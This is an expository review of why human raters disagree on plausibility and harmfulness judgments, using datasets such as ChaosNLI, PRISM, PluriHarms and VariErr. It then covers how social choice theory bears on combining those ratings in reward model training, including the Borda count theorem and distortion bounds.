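In one story, Uncle Jock can't believe he is rich, and a year later he is poor again. Of 100 people choosing an event to fill the gap, 48 chose "He went to town and spent on extravagant things" and 52 chose "Jock poorly managed his finances". Both events make good sense, and all 100 people might have said so if asked about each one separately. The close vote shows that the two events are about equally plausible, but not whether people disagree about how plausible either one is. The same is true of a close vote between two chatbot replies.

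With 100 labels per item, the majority label differed from the original for 25% and 32% of the items from the two inference datasets, and for 11% of the stories, which originally had one label each. For example, three of five original raters had accepted that a woman wearing headphones on a bench is listening to music. Of the 100 new raters, 93 said that this doesn't follow, although it is surely plausible.

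The splits were reproducible. Nie and colleagues had 100 other people label 200 items from each of the three sources, then measured the distance between the two groups' label shares on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was 0.04 to 0.07, compared with 0.30 to 0.38 when every label was assumed to be equally popular.

### One uncertain inference or several readings

A stable split can have more than one explanation. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) identified ten sources of disagreement in 450 items from ChaosNLI and 60 others. They conclude that the same kind of split can come from a single uncertain inference or from several readings of the sentences, each of which may lead to a definite answer.

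In one item, a speaker says that something is absurd, and "Sir James nodded again." Asked whether it follows that Sir James thinks it's absurd, 63 of 100 raters said that it does, 35 said that it neither follows nor conflicts, and 2 saw a contradiction. The raters may all understand the scene in the same way and think that a nod probably means agreement, but differ over whether "probably" is enough to say that the conclusion follows.

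In another item, a speaker says that a venue isn't large enough and recalls about forty thousand people squeezing into it. The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three of five raters said this follows from the premise, two said it contradicts it, and nobody chose the option in between. The answer depends on what counts as "many", since forty thousand may be few for a stadium but is a lot of people to have in one place.

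If we score "follows" as 100, "neither" as 50 and "contradicts" as 0, the mean for Sir James is 80.5, a fair summary of a belief that many raters may share. The mean for the venue is 60, which is close to "neither", an answer no one gave. Averaging is useful when people make slightly different estimates of the same thing, because their differences partly cancel out, but when they are answering different questions, the average may not be an answer to any of them.

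Jiang and de Marneffe also suggest that, for an item like Sir James's nod, the share of raters who say "follows" can represent how strongly one person believes the hypothesis. This works only if people's standards vary in the right way. If everyone thinks agreement is 80% likely, all of them will say "follows" when their standard is 70%, and none will when it is 95%. In the hidden-scale model of ratings, too, the labels depend on the thresholds as much as on the beliefs.

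Labels alone often can't show why raters disagree. In one ChaosNLI example, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise. Of 100 raters, 50 accepted that the person is "falling to safety" and 50 said that this does not follow. They may all have thought it fairly likely, or they may have disagreed about whether gliding is a kind of falling. Jiang and de Marneffe propose collecting slider ratings or written explanations to find out, but they did not do so.

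Agreement can also hide alternative readings. One premise in their sample says that "co-requesters" cannot restrict the timing of a product's release after it is issued. Of 100 raters, 90 said it follows that co-requesters "cannot restrict timing", though the answer depends on whether the question is about the time before or after that point. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) also treats ambiguity in the text as a central source of disagreement in this task.

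### Strange events and abstract words

Abstract language seems especially open to interpretation. In *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement*, Eichel and Schulte im Walde (2024) asked people to rate the plausibility of simple events made up of a subject, a verb and an object. Some events came from Wikipedia, such as "law prohibits discrimination". A program made the others by randomly replacing two of the three words in a Wikipedia event, with the aim of producing implausible events such as "humour requires merger". After removing unreliable answers, the researchers had 15,571 ratings of 1,733 events, about nine per event.

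They counted a majority as clear if at least 70% of the ratings for an event fell on the same side of the scale.

| Source of the event | Clearly plausible | Clearly implausible | No clear majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 622 | 11 | 229 |
| Random replacement | 309 | 46 | 516 |

People reached no clear majority on 59% of the altered events, compared with 27% of the Wikipedia events. They judged only 5% of the altered events clearly implausible. Eichel and Schulte im Walde conclude that people tend to rate events as plausible and disagree more about implausible events.

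The second conclusion needs qualification. The altered events were meant to be implausible, but raters found over a third of them clearly plausible, so many of the events that divided people may just be odd. Raters also had to move the slider away from the middle, so anyone who found an event middling had to pick a side, which can turn a small difference between raters into a split. Finally, the researchers dropped raters who had rejected more than three quarters of the Wikipedia events they saw, but applied no equivalent check to the altered events. Dropping these raters probably increased agreement about the Wikipedia events.

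In both groups, events with more abstract words were more likely to be rated plausible by a majority, even when a program had put the words together at random, and events with concrete words were more likely to seem implausible. The researchers suggest that concrete words call up a fixed picture, so rain breaking a belly is easy to reject. "Humour requires merger" calls up no such picture, and a cooperative reader can invent a meaning for it. If so, some of the disagreement about abstract events comes from readers who have invented different meanings or given up looking for one.

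### Questions with one official answer

Benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, often treat questions about plausibility as having one right answer. For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) took 125 questions from each of two benchmarks, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. They collected five ratings of every answer on a scale from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"), and no rater saw more than one answer to the same question. For 28 of the 125 questions in each benchmark (22.4%), the official answer did not have the highest mean rating.

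One question says that Ash retook a failed test and "redeemed themselves", and asks how Ash will feel. These are the ratings:

| Answer | Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| Accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| Proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

"Proud" got the highest mean but is not the official answer. The margin is small, though, and the two answers would have tied if the person who gave "relieved" a 2 had given it a 5. Since different people rated each answer, a single strict rater can decide which one gets the higher mean, and some of the 22.4% is probably due to chance.

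Chance doesn't fully explain the mismatches. Palta and colleagues read the mismatched questions and found that many were ambiguous or had answers that didn't fit the question, while most questions in a comparison sample had no prominent problem. People who saw all the answers together and chose the best also had more trouble with the mismatched questions. On Social IQa, they picked the official answer 94% of the time for the other questions but 71% of the time for the mismatched ones. The average for nine language models of the period fell further, from 84% to 54%.

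The question format also affected the results. When people could compare all the answers and pick one, the majority choice matched the official answer for over 87% of questions, more often than the answer with the highest mean rating did. Ash can feel relieved, accomplished and proud at once, so high ratings for all three need not conflict, but a multiple-choice question makes people pick only one.

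*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem when 117 people used sliders to answer questions from nine benchmarks. Their judgments matched the official label 69.7% of the time on average, and 68% on a version of Social IQa. Several of the other benchmarks concern morality, humour or supportive language, so the overall figure does not measure disagreement about plausibility.

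### When people see more of the situation

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when given more context. They showed raters either two words, two sentences containing those words, or a whole paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the standardised ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. If people disagreed because they filled in missing details differently, more context should have reduced the disagreement.

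Most people shown only the words "boating" and "picnicking" agreed that one may or may not involve the other. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, they split into a group that saw a contradiction and a smaller group that stayed neutral. Longer texts are more tiring, which could make ratings vary more even if people interpret the text the same way. Tiredness alone shouldn't create separate groups, so the researchers checked how much better a mixture of curves fit the ratings than a single curve. The improvement grew from words to sentences but not from sentences to paragraphs, so the evidence that a full paragraph divides readers further is weak.

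*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used 225 items whose premises were originally photo captions. Five people judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photo, giving a label, a reason and a confidence score from 1 to 6 each time.

The photo reduced disagreement for 63 items and increased it for 85, but the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. A photo can settle a question that the caption left open, but it also shows other things that people interpret differently. All the items were originally labeled "neither", so the result may not apply to clearer cases.

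Confidence fell only slightly when people disagreed, from an average of about 5.4 for unanimous items to 4.7 for items that split three to two. Riedler and colleagues suggest that people can be confident in competing interpretations, as we would expect if an item can have several readings. But the scores are ambiguous, since the uncertainty of an event can itself make a rater very sure that "neither" is the right label.

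Some differences appeared only in the written reasons. The researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair written by one person who judged the same hypothesis once with the caption and once with the photo. In 157 pairs, the person kept the same label but gave a different reason.

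## How can real disagreement be told from error?

Suppose the five raters who gave Reply X scores of 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1 score it again a month later. In the same rater order, they might now give 5, 5, 4, 1 and 2, or they might give 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5. Either way the set of scores is the same, so the reply's soft label doesn't change. But in the first case the raters would have kept their views, and in the second four of the five would have more or less reversed theirs.

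New groups of raters closely reproduced the label shares in ChaosNLI and the average ratings in ProbCOPA, but that can't show whether each person would give the same answer again. If 60 of 100 people firmly find a reply sensible and 40 firmly don't, a new group will also split about 60 to 40. It will do the same if everyone is unsure and says "sensible" with a probability of 60%. Telling these cases apart requires asking the same people twice. The firm raters would always repeat their answer, while the unsure ones would repeat it only 52% of the time.

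### Answers with no view behind them

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers worry about how to combine judgments when they should first ask whether each judgment expresses a view at all. They start from research on opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave essentially random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Such people may answer only to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no view on the question.

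Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four categories:

| Category | What lies behind the answer | How to test for it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view on the question | Repeat the same item later | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
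| Measurement artifact | A misread task, inattention or a confusing form | Change the order of items, and look for scores that make no sense for the item | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A view the rater holds, though perhaps not firmly | Check that answers hold up over time, across wordings and across related items | Train on it, and keep disagreement |

These tests can't detect when raters consistently interpret the question differently. One rater may reject every reply that contains a factual mistake, while another rejects only replies that don't fit the conversation. Both would pass every test in the table. To find such differences, the researchers recommend interviewing raters and comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

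Most judgments of plausibility are probably constructed on the spot, since few people have a settled opinion on whether a drought contaminates water. These judgments can still have value. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone prefers reply A to reply B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on this as a weak preference. They object that the usual models would treat a random answer, or one that depends on which reply came first, the same way.

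### Two scores from the same rater

Their evidence comes from two datasets, neither of which is about plausibility. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100.

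Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Both figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts and replies. In nearly all the others the replies differed, and a rater may have good reason to score different replies differently. A further check found 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs inconsistent, but the researchers' description suggests that they matched these pairs by prompt alone. If so, many of the pairs will consist of two models' replies to one prompt, because PRISM's opening screen showed up to four such replies, which make up to six pairs.

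In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same request twice. The 673 observations come from just seven pairs of similar requests. In four of these pairs, the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other. In at least 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater gave the higher score to the request the researchers had judged more harmful.

The three pairs they judged equivalent are better evidence. Across them, 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to one about manipulating boron levels to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average score also fell from 80 for the first request to 65 for the second, so the second wording probably seemed less dangerous to many people. For two requests about reverse-engineering an app, the averages were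 almost equal (48 and 49), yet 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points. Since these changes largely cancelled out, they look more like inconsistency in individual raters than a shared response to the wording.

The researchers also examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points. For example, one person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

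These numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. All 44 cases failed the same test, a repeated item, and the researchers classified them by reading the content rather than by test result. They counted all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about them.

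Some of the repeat ratings may not have been made on separate occasions. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two replies from the same model side by side. One person gave identical replies scores of 100 and 50. Both replies answered a thank-you and referred to earlier advice about investing, so they probably appeared on one screen. Someone who sees the same text twice may not take much care with the second slider. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores.

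### Do strict raters only look consistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changes the majority's verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. The dataset has no repeated items, so they measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of a rater's scores on a theme, such as privacy, by the average variance of random sets of the same size from that rater's scores. Raters with below-median ratios, the more consistent ones, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the mean harm score was -0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the combined judgments more lenient.

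But strict raters could seem consistent simply because their scores are close to 100 and have little room to vary. Dividing by the rater's own variance partly corrects for this, because crowding near the top shrinks both numbers.

For example, suppose a lenient rater gives 10, 20 and 30 to three requests on a mild theme, and 70, 80 and 90 to three on a serious theme. A strict rater sees the requests the same way but adds 30 points to each score, up to the maximum of 100, giving 40, 50 and 60, then 100, 100 and 100. The lenient rater's ratio is 0.09 for both themes, while the strict rater's is 0.13 for the mild theme and 0 for the serious one, an average of 0.06. The strict rater looks more consistent, although neither has made any random errors. This effect could explain some of the correlation, and comparing raters with similar average scores would help to show how much.

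A more basic problem is that variation within a theme need not be inconsistency. Li and colleagues deliberately generated requests at different levels of harm. On firearms, these ranged from a question about the legal steps for buying a gun to a request for a guide to smuggling guns. A rater who scores the first request 5 and the second 95 is drawing a sensible distinction, but will have a higher variance than one who gives 85 to anything that mentions guns. Some of the raters judged inconsistent may have been distinguishing more carefully between requests.

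The 18.6% is also doubtful. In the detailed results, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters. The majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they used only raters with low ratios, and on 11 when they used only raters with high ratios. These add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, so the headline figure may include verdicts that changed when the consistent raters were removed. Many of the prompts were also borderline by design, so dropping half the raters at random would probably have changed some verdicts too.

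Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they leave open whether filtering or reweighting would improve one. They found that the ratio varied more between themes than between raters, so removing whole raters is an imprecise remedy.

Li and colleagues interpret the disagreement in PluriHarms differently, as a reflection of who the raters are. People who had seen more toxic content online tended to give higher scores, for example, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Their model also had no separate term for each rater, although each rater gave 150 scores, so the effects probably look more certain than they are.

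### Does the kind of task settle the question?

Kraus and Kroll, who would keep the disagreement in tasks at the subjective end of their range, offer a reply to the argument about non-attitudes. They predict, for instance, that people will disagree over whether a sentence expressing pity and ending in "Bless them!" counts as religious speech, and that their answers will vary with where they live and who they are. This suggests checking whether answers vary with people's backgrounds, because random answers shouldn't.

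Ghafouri and colleagues worry most about non-attitudes, or responses from people who have no view, on subjective tasks. A question can have several valid answers and still attract such responses. A developer can therefore judge from how subjective a task is whether valid disagreement is possible, but not whether a particular answer is valid.

The two papers conflict over what to tell raters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend concrete criteria with examples, and separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Kraus and Kroll warn that rigid rules can suppress the everyday understanding researchers want to measure, and prefer to rely on concepts that most people grasp but can't define precisely. For plausibility, it seems best to combine the two by asking separately about things raters can check, such as contradictions, and leaving "Does this make sense?" largely undefined.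 Kraus and Kroll also advise running a small pilot and checking whether clearer instructions would resolve each disagreement.

### Asking raters to review their own labels

Raters can also decide which of their own labels were mistakes. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 inference items from ChaosNLI and write a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could give an item several labels or answer "I don't know". At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

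The raters stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 89%. By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels they had given the items were errors, about 15%. Removing these errors reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Much of the disagreement therefore remained after the raters had corrected themselves. When the researchers instead kept only labels whose explanations had majority support from the other raters, alpha rose to 0.69, but that filter removes minority opinions by design.

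In one item, a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and raters had to decide whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater said it does, but all four raters, including that one, later rejected the explanation. Another said that $5 contradicts the text, then changed their mind, although two of the other three raters accepted the explanation. Both labels count as errors, but the second looks more like a defensible reading that the rater gave up.

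An unpopular label is often not an error. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the 100 original ChaosNLI raters had chosen them, only 35 of the first 100 were errors. Ranking them by how often the other three raters had accepted the explanations put 47 errors in the first 100. GPT-4, which also read the explanations, found 46. So developers who discard the rarest labels will also discard many that raters would still defend a month later.

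Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these data to separate the difficulty of an item, lasting differences between raters and momentary lapses. They first defined an error as a departure from the consensus. Under that definition, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, a rise in probability from roughly 6% to 35%. They then counted as errors only the labels that raters later rejected themselves, and the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items. People who departed from the consensus on ambiguous items thus tended to stand by their choice. The result is only suggestive, though, because there were just four raters and the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the labels.

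Chew and colleagues also propose testing whether a task has one shared truth or several individual ones by looking at who accepts whose explanations. If acceptance depends mostly on the item, raters are probably trying to answer the same question and finding some items harder than others. If certain raters keep accepting each other's explanations and rejecting everyone else's, they may share an interpretation. Finding such groups would take many more than four raters.

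### When an argument changes the rating

A change of mind doesn't prove that the first answer was wrong. The raters in VariErr read other people's explanations while reviewing their own, and those explanations may have persuaded them.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how much arguments affect plausibility ratings. They took 100 questions from their earlier study of Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, with the official answer and one other answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. Five people then rated each answer from 1 to 5 after reading one of the arguments, and five more did so after reading both. These are the mean ratings:

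| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa, official | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Social IQa, other | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, official | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| CommonsenseQA, other | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The ratings with no argument came from the earlier study, so the table compares groups and doesn't show anyone changing their mind. The safest comparison is between the two groups in the new study that each read one argument. Their mean ratings differ by 0.6 to 1.1 points, a large gap on a five-point scale.

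A changed rating could reflect instability or reasonable updating, depending on what the rater had already considered. The arguments contain no new evidence about the situation and only point out what might be true of it. For example, a dropped glass will probably break, but it might land on a rubber mat. A rater who had already allowed for that has no reason to change their rating, but one who had pictured only a hard floor does. Suppose this second rater thinks a glass breaks 90% of the time on a hard floor and 20% on a soft surface. If they now realize there is a 30% chance of a soft surface, their estimate should fall from 90% to 69%.

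Other shifts in ratings are harder to defend. One argument against the bedroom as a place to listen to the radio in private was that many people share one. Raters already knew that, and GPT-4o would have produced an argument against any answer, so the argument gave them no new information. Arguments *for* the official answers also seem to have lowered their ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people suspect that it is open to doubt. That suspicion has no bearing on whether the answer is plausible, though it can be sensible in conversation.

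To tell whether raters have changed their minds or their ratings are just unstable, researchers could show them both arguments, varying which comes first, then ask for another rating weeks later without the arguments. If a rater has learned something, the order shouldn't matter much and the new rating should last. If the rating follows whichever argument came last, or later returns to its old value, the arguments probably had only a passing effect.

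### A procedure for plausibility ratings

Developers can check how consistent their raters are without repeating every judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. At $0.50 per judgment, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to detect someone who answers at random but not to rank ordinary raters. A rater who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeated items could easily have a true consistency rate anywhere from 58% to 92%.

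Another 10% to 15% of items should have a reworded version. For plausibility, the new wording must describe the same event, as in "The ballerina splashed the cellist" and "The cellist was splashed by the ballerina." Showing the versions to different raters tests whether the wording shifts the average rating. Some raters need to see both versions, several days apart, to test whether the wording changes individual judgments.

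Raters also need an "unsure" option separate from the middle of the scale. Without one, a middle rating could mean either that the reply is moderately plausible or that the rater couldn't tell what it meant. If many people choose "unsure", the item or the instructions may be unclear. Developers should record these answers rather than count them as rejections, as Google did with "maybe" when it trained LaMDA.

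Written explanations take much more time. In VariErr, each of the four raters spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 20 minutes of combined work per item, so it makes sense to reserve explanations for contested items. When reviewing an item, raters should first see only their own explanation and record whether they still accept it. They can read the others' explanations afterwards, which keeps corrected mistakes separate from changes of mind.

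The repeated scores also give an estimate of how much of the disagreement is noise. The estimate is the squared difference between each rater's two scores, averaged across raters and then halved. In the opening example, the variance of Reply X's scores is 3.3. If the second round is 5, 5, 4, 1 and 2, the noise is 0.2, so nearly all the disagreement is stable. If the second round is 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, the noise is 5, which is more than the total variance, so there is no sign of stable disagreement. An estimate from five raters is very rough, so developers should pool many items of the same kind before deciding how much of the disagreement to keep.

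## What does each way of combining judgments reward?

Even after developers have removed the errors they can find, raters will still disagree about some replies, and an ordinary reward model needs one score for each. Combining their judgments into that score is like an election in which the replies are candidates and the judgments are ballots. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, shows that different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Likewise, different ways of combining the same plausibility ratings can favor different replies.

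### One set of ratings, two winners

Suppose 100 people rate three replies to a prompt, A, B and C, on a scale of 1 to 5. Sixty of them give A a 4, B a 3 and C a 2. The other forty give A a 1, B a 5 and C a 4. If each rater prefers the reply they scored higher, A beats B by 60 votes to 40 and beats C by the same margin, while B beats C by 100 to 0.

| Way of combining the judgments | A | B | C | Ranked first |
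|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 | B |
| Median score | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Share of raters giving 4 or 5 | 60% | 40% | 40% | A |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Average share of the vote | 60% | 70% | 20% | B |

The last row is the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average share of the vote against each other option. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, which averages to 70%.

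A Bradley-Terry reward model can rank either A or B first, depending on which votes are in its training data. If developers record only the majority's choice for each pair, A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so A gets the highest reward. If they include every vote, the loss is smallest when B's reward is 0.31 above A's and C's is 1.24 below A's. The model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do. It can't match all three results because B's unanimous win over C requires a large gap between those two, while A's narrow wins require small gaps between A and each of them.

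Without C, training on every vote puts A 0.41 above B, and A ranks first whichever labels developers use. So whether A or B wins can depend on a reply that nobody prefers to B. C still carries some information. The forty raters who prefer B rank C between B and A, while the sixty who prefer A rank nothing between A and B. The Borda count treats the number of replies ranked between two others as a rough sign of how strongly a rater prefers one to the other.

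*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent systems have used majority labels. Bradley-Terry training on such labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. When only one rater judges each pair, the label is one randomly drawn vote, but a model that learns from many similar pairs will learn something closer to the pooled votes.

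### The Borda count theorem

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training on pooled votes always ranks replies by their Borda counts. Their theorem covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. This could be who the rater is, what they know, or how they understood an ambiguous sentence.

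The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a model that can give each reply any reward. It also assumes the loss has a minimum, which a small penalty on large rewards guarantees.

The proof starts from the fact that at the minimum, a slight change in one reply's reward doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero. For each pair, the gradient is the predicted share of votes minus the actual share. Leaving out the small penalty, this gives the following equation for every reply a:

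sum over c of σ(r(a) - r(c)) = sum over c of p(a, c)

Here c runs over the other replies, r is the reward, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)) is the Bradley-Terry formula, and p(a, c) is the share of raters who prefer a to c. In the example, the model predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B and 78% prefer A to C. The actual share is 60% in both cases, so each prediction is off by about 18 points, but the two predictions add up to 120%, as the actual shares do.

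Halpern and colleagues finish the proof quickly by counting each reply as tied with itself, which adds one half to both sides. The left side is then the same increasing function of r(a) for every reply, and the right side is a's total share of the vote. One reply therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. They trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results.

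The more often a reply comes up, the more comparisons with it count. If developers draw both replies in each pair independently from the same pool, B ranks first only if C makes up more than 20% of the pool. With one copy of each reply, C's share is a third. Adding three paraphrases of A or B would cut it to a sixth and put A first, although no rater has changed their mind. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to near-copies among the faults that reward models inherit from the Borda count. Language models often produce near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to give less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but developers must then decide how to measure closeness.

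### When does the ranking match average utility?

Utility is how good a reply is for a particular person. For plausibility, we can treat a rater's score as their utility if raters use the scale the same way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which pooled votes rank replies by average utility. It concerns deviations, the differences between a rater's utility for a reply and the average utility for that reply. Deviations must follow the same distribution for every reply and be independent across replies. For any two replies, the gap between their deviations must also be able to come arbitrarily close to zero. Random errors of similar size on every reply would meet the condition.

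Contested replies usually don't meet these conditions. In the five-rater example, Reply X's scores are much more spread out than Reply Y's, so the distributions differ. In the A, B, C example, the people who score A above its average are the same people who score B and C below theirs, so the differences aren't independent. As a result, A gets 60% of the vote on average and C only 20%, even though they have the same mean.

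Meeting the condition guarantees a match, but the top reply can match without it, as B does here. In another example from the paper, the top reply doesn't match. Option a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, option b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and option c is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But b beats c by 90 to 10, so b's average share of the vote is 65%, compared with 60% for a. Pooled training therefore ranks b first, while majority labels would give the same order as the averages.

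No other way of learning from the votes can fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons aren't always enough to determine which option has the higher average utility. To adapt their argument to a five-point scale, suppose everyone gives reply P a 3. In one population, half the people give reply Q a 5 and half give it a 2, for a mean of 3.5. In another, half give Q a 4 and half give it a 1, for a mean of 2.5. Both populations split evenly between P and Q, so any method that uses only the votes must rank them the same way in both, and that ranking will be wrong in at least one.

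An even split could also mean that everyone is indifferent. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per rater, instead of one, can reveal the mix of preferences in a population if those preferences have a suitably simple structure. For plausibility, asking raters for scores may be easier.

### How much can comparisons cost?

Raters sometimes choose the reply they would score lower, but less often when their preference is stronger, so their votes carry some information about preference strength. If the sixty raters who score A one point above B choose A 78% of the time, and the forty who score B four points above A choose B 99% of the time, A gets about 47% of the votes and loses. If all the raters always chose the reply they scored higher, A would win with 60%, and the votes wouldn't show that its supporters had the weaker preference.

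Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this idea to work out how far preference training can fall short. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, where β sets how consistent the choices are. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, average utility could have been twice as high.

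If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(-β))/(1 - e^(-β))

They prove that pooled Bradley-Terry training without a penalty for moving away from the original model has a distortion higher than this value but no higher than the value's square.

| β | How often people choose a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower limit for any method | Upper limit for pooled Bradley-Terry training |
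|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof of the lower limit uses a small group with strong preferences. With β at 5, suppose about 5% of people value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 95% value the special reply at 0 and the others at 0.02. Votes then split evenly between any two replies. The special reply has an average utility of 0.048, compared with 0.019 for each of the others, but no one could identify it from the votes.

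The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point can increase the distortion. If most comparisons involve a reply the language model hardly ever produces, the reward model will fit those comparisons well and may misjudge the replies the language model does produce. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether it can grow that fast when the compared replies come from the language model's starting distribution.

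Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower limit, with or without the penalty. It looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote, and it needs no reward model. Its worst-case guarantee is good, but it isn't the best method in every case. With the original 60-to-40 votes and no penalty, it would always produce A, whose mean score is one point below B's.

These limits describe the worst possible populations, and typical losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from real ratings of four coffees, then measured distortion separately for different groups. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning, which gave everyone the same mix, and 1.08 under a method that could give different groups different mixes.

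### What the reward model can tell apart

The Borda count theorem assumes that every reply can have its own reward. Real reward models turn the prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and calculate a reward from that. So two replies with the same embedding must get the same reward.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) compares a reward model's loss with that of a model that predicts every vote share exactly, and splits the excess into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different replies as the same. The agreement cost arises when no set of rewards can fit the votes between the replies that the model still distinguishes.

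Votes that form a cycle are the clearest case in which no set of rewards fits the votes exactly. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer the first of three replies to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Fitting each result requires a reward gap of ln 2, about 0.69, but the gaps around a loop must add up to zero. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a cycle must exist whenever no reply wins all its majority contests. The votes on A, B and C contain no cycle, since A wins both of its contests, but no set of rewards fits them exactly either.

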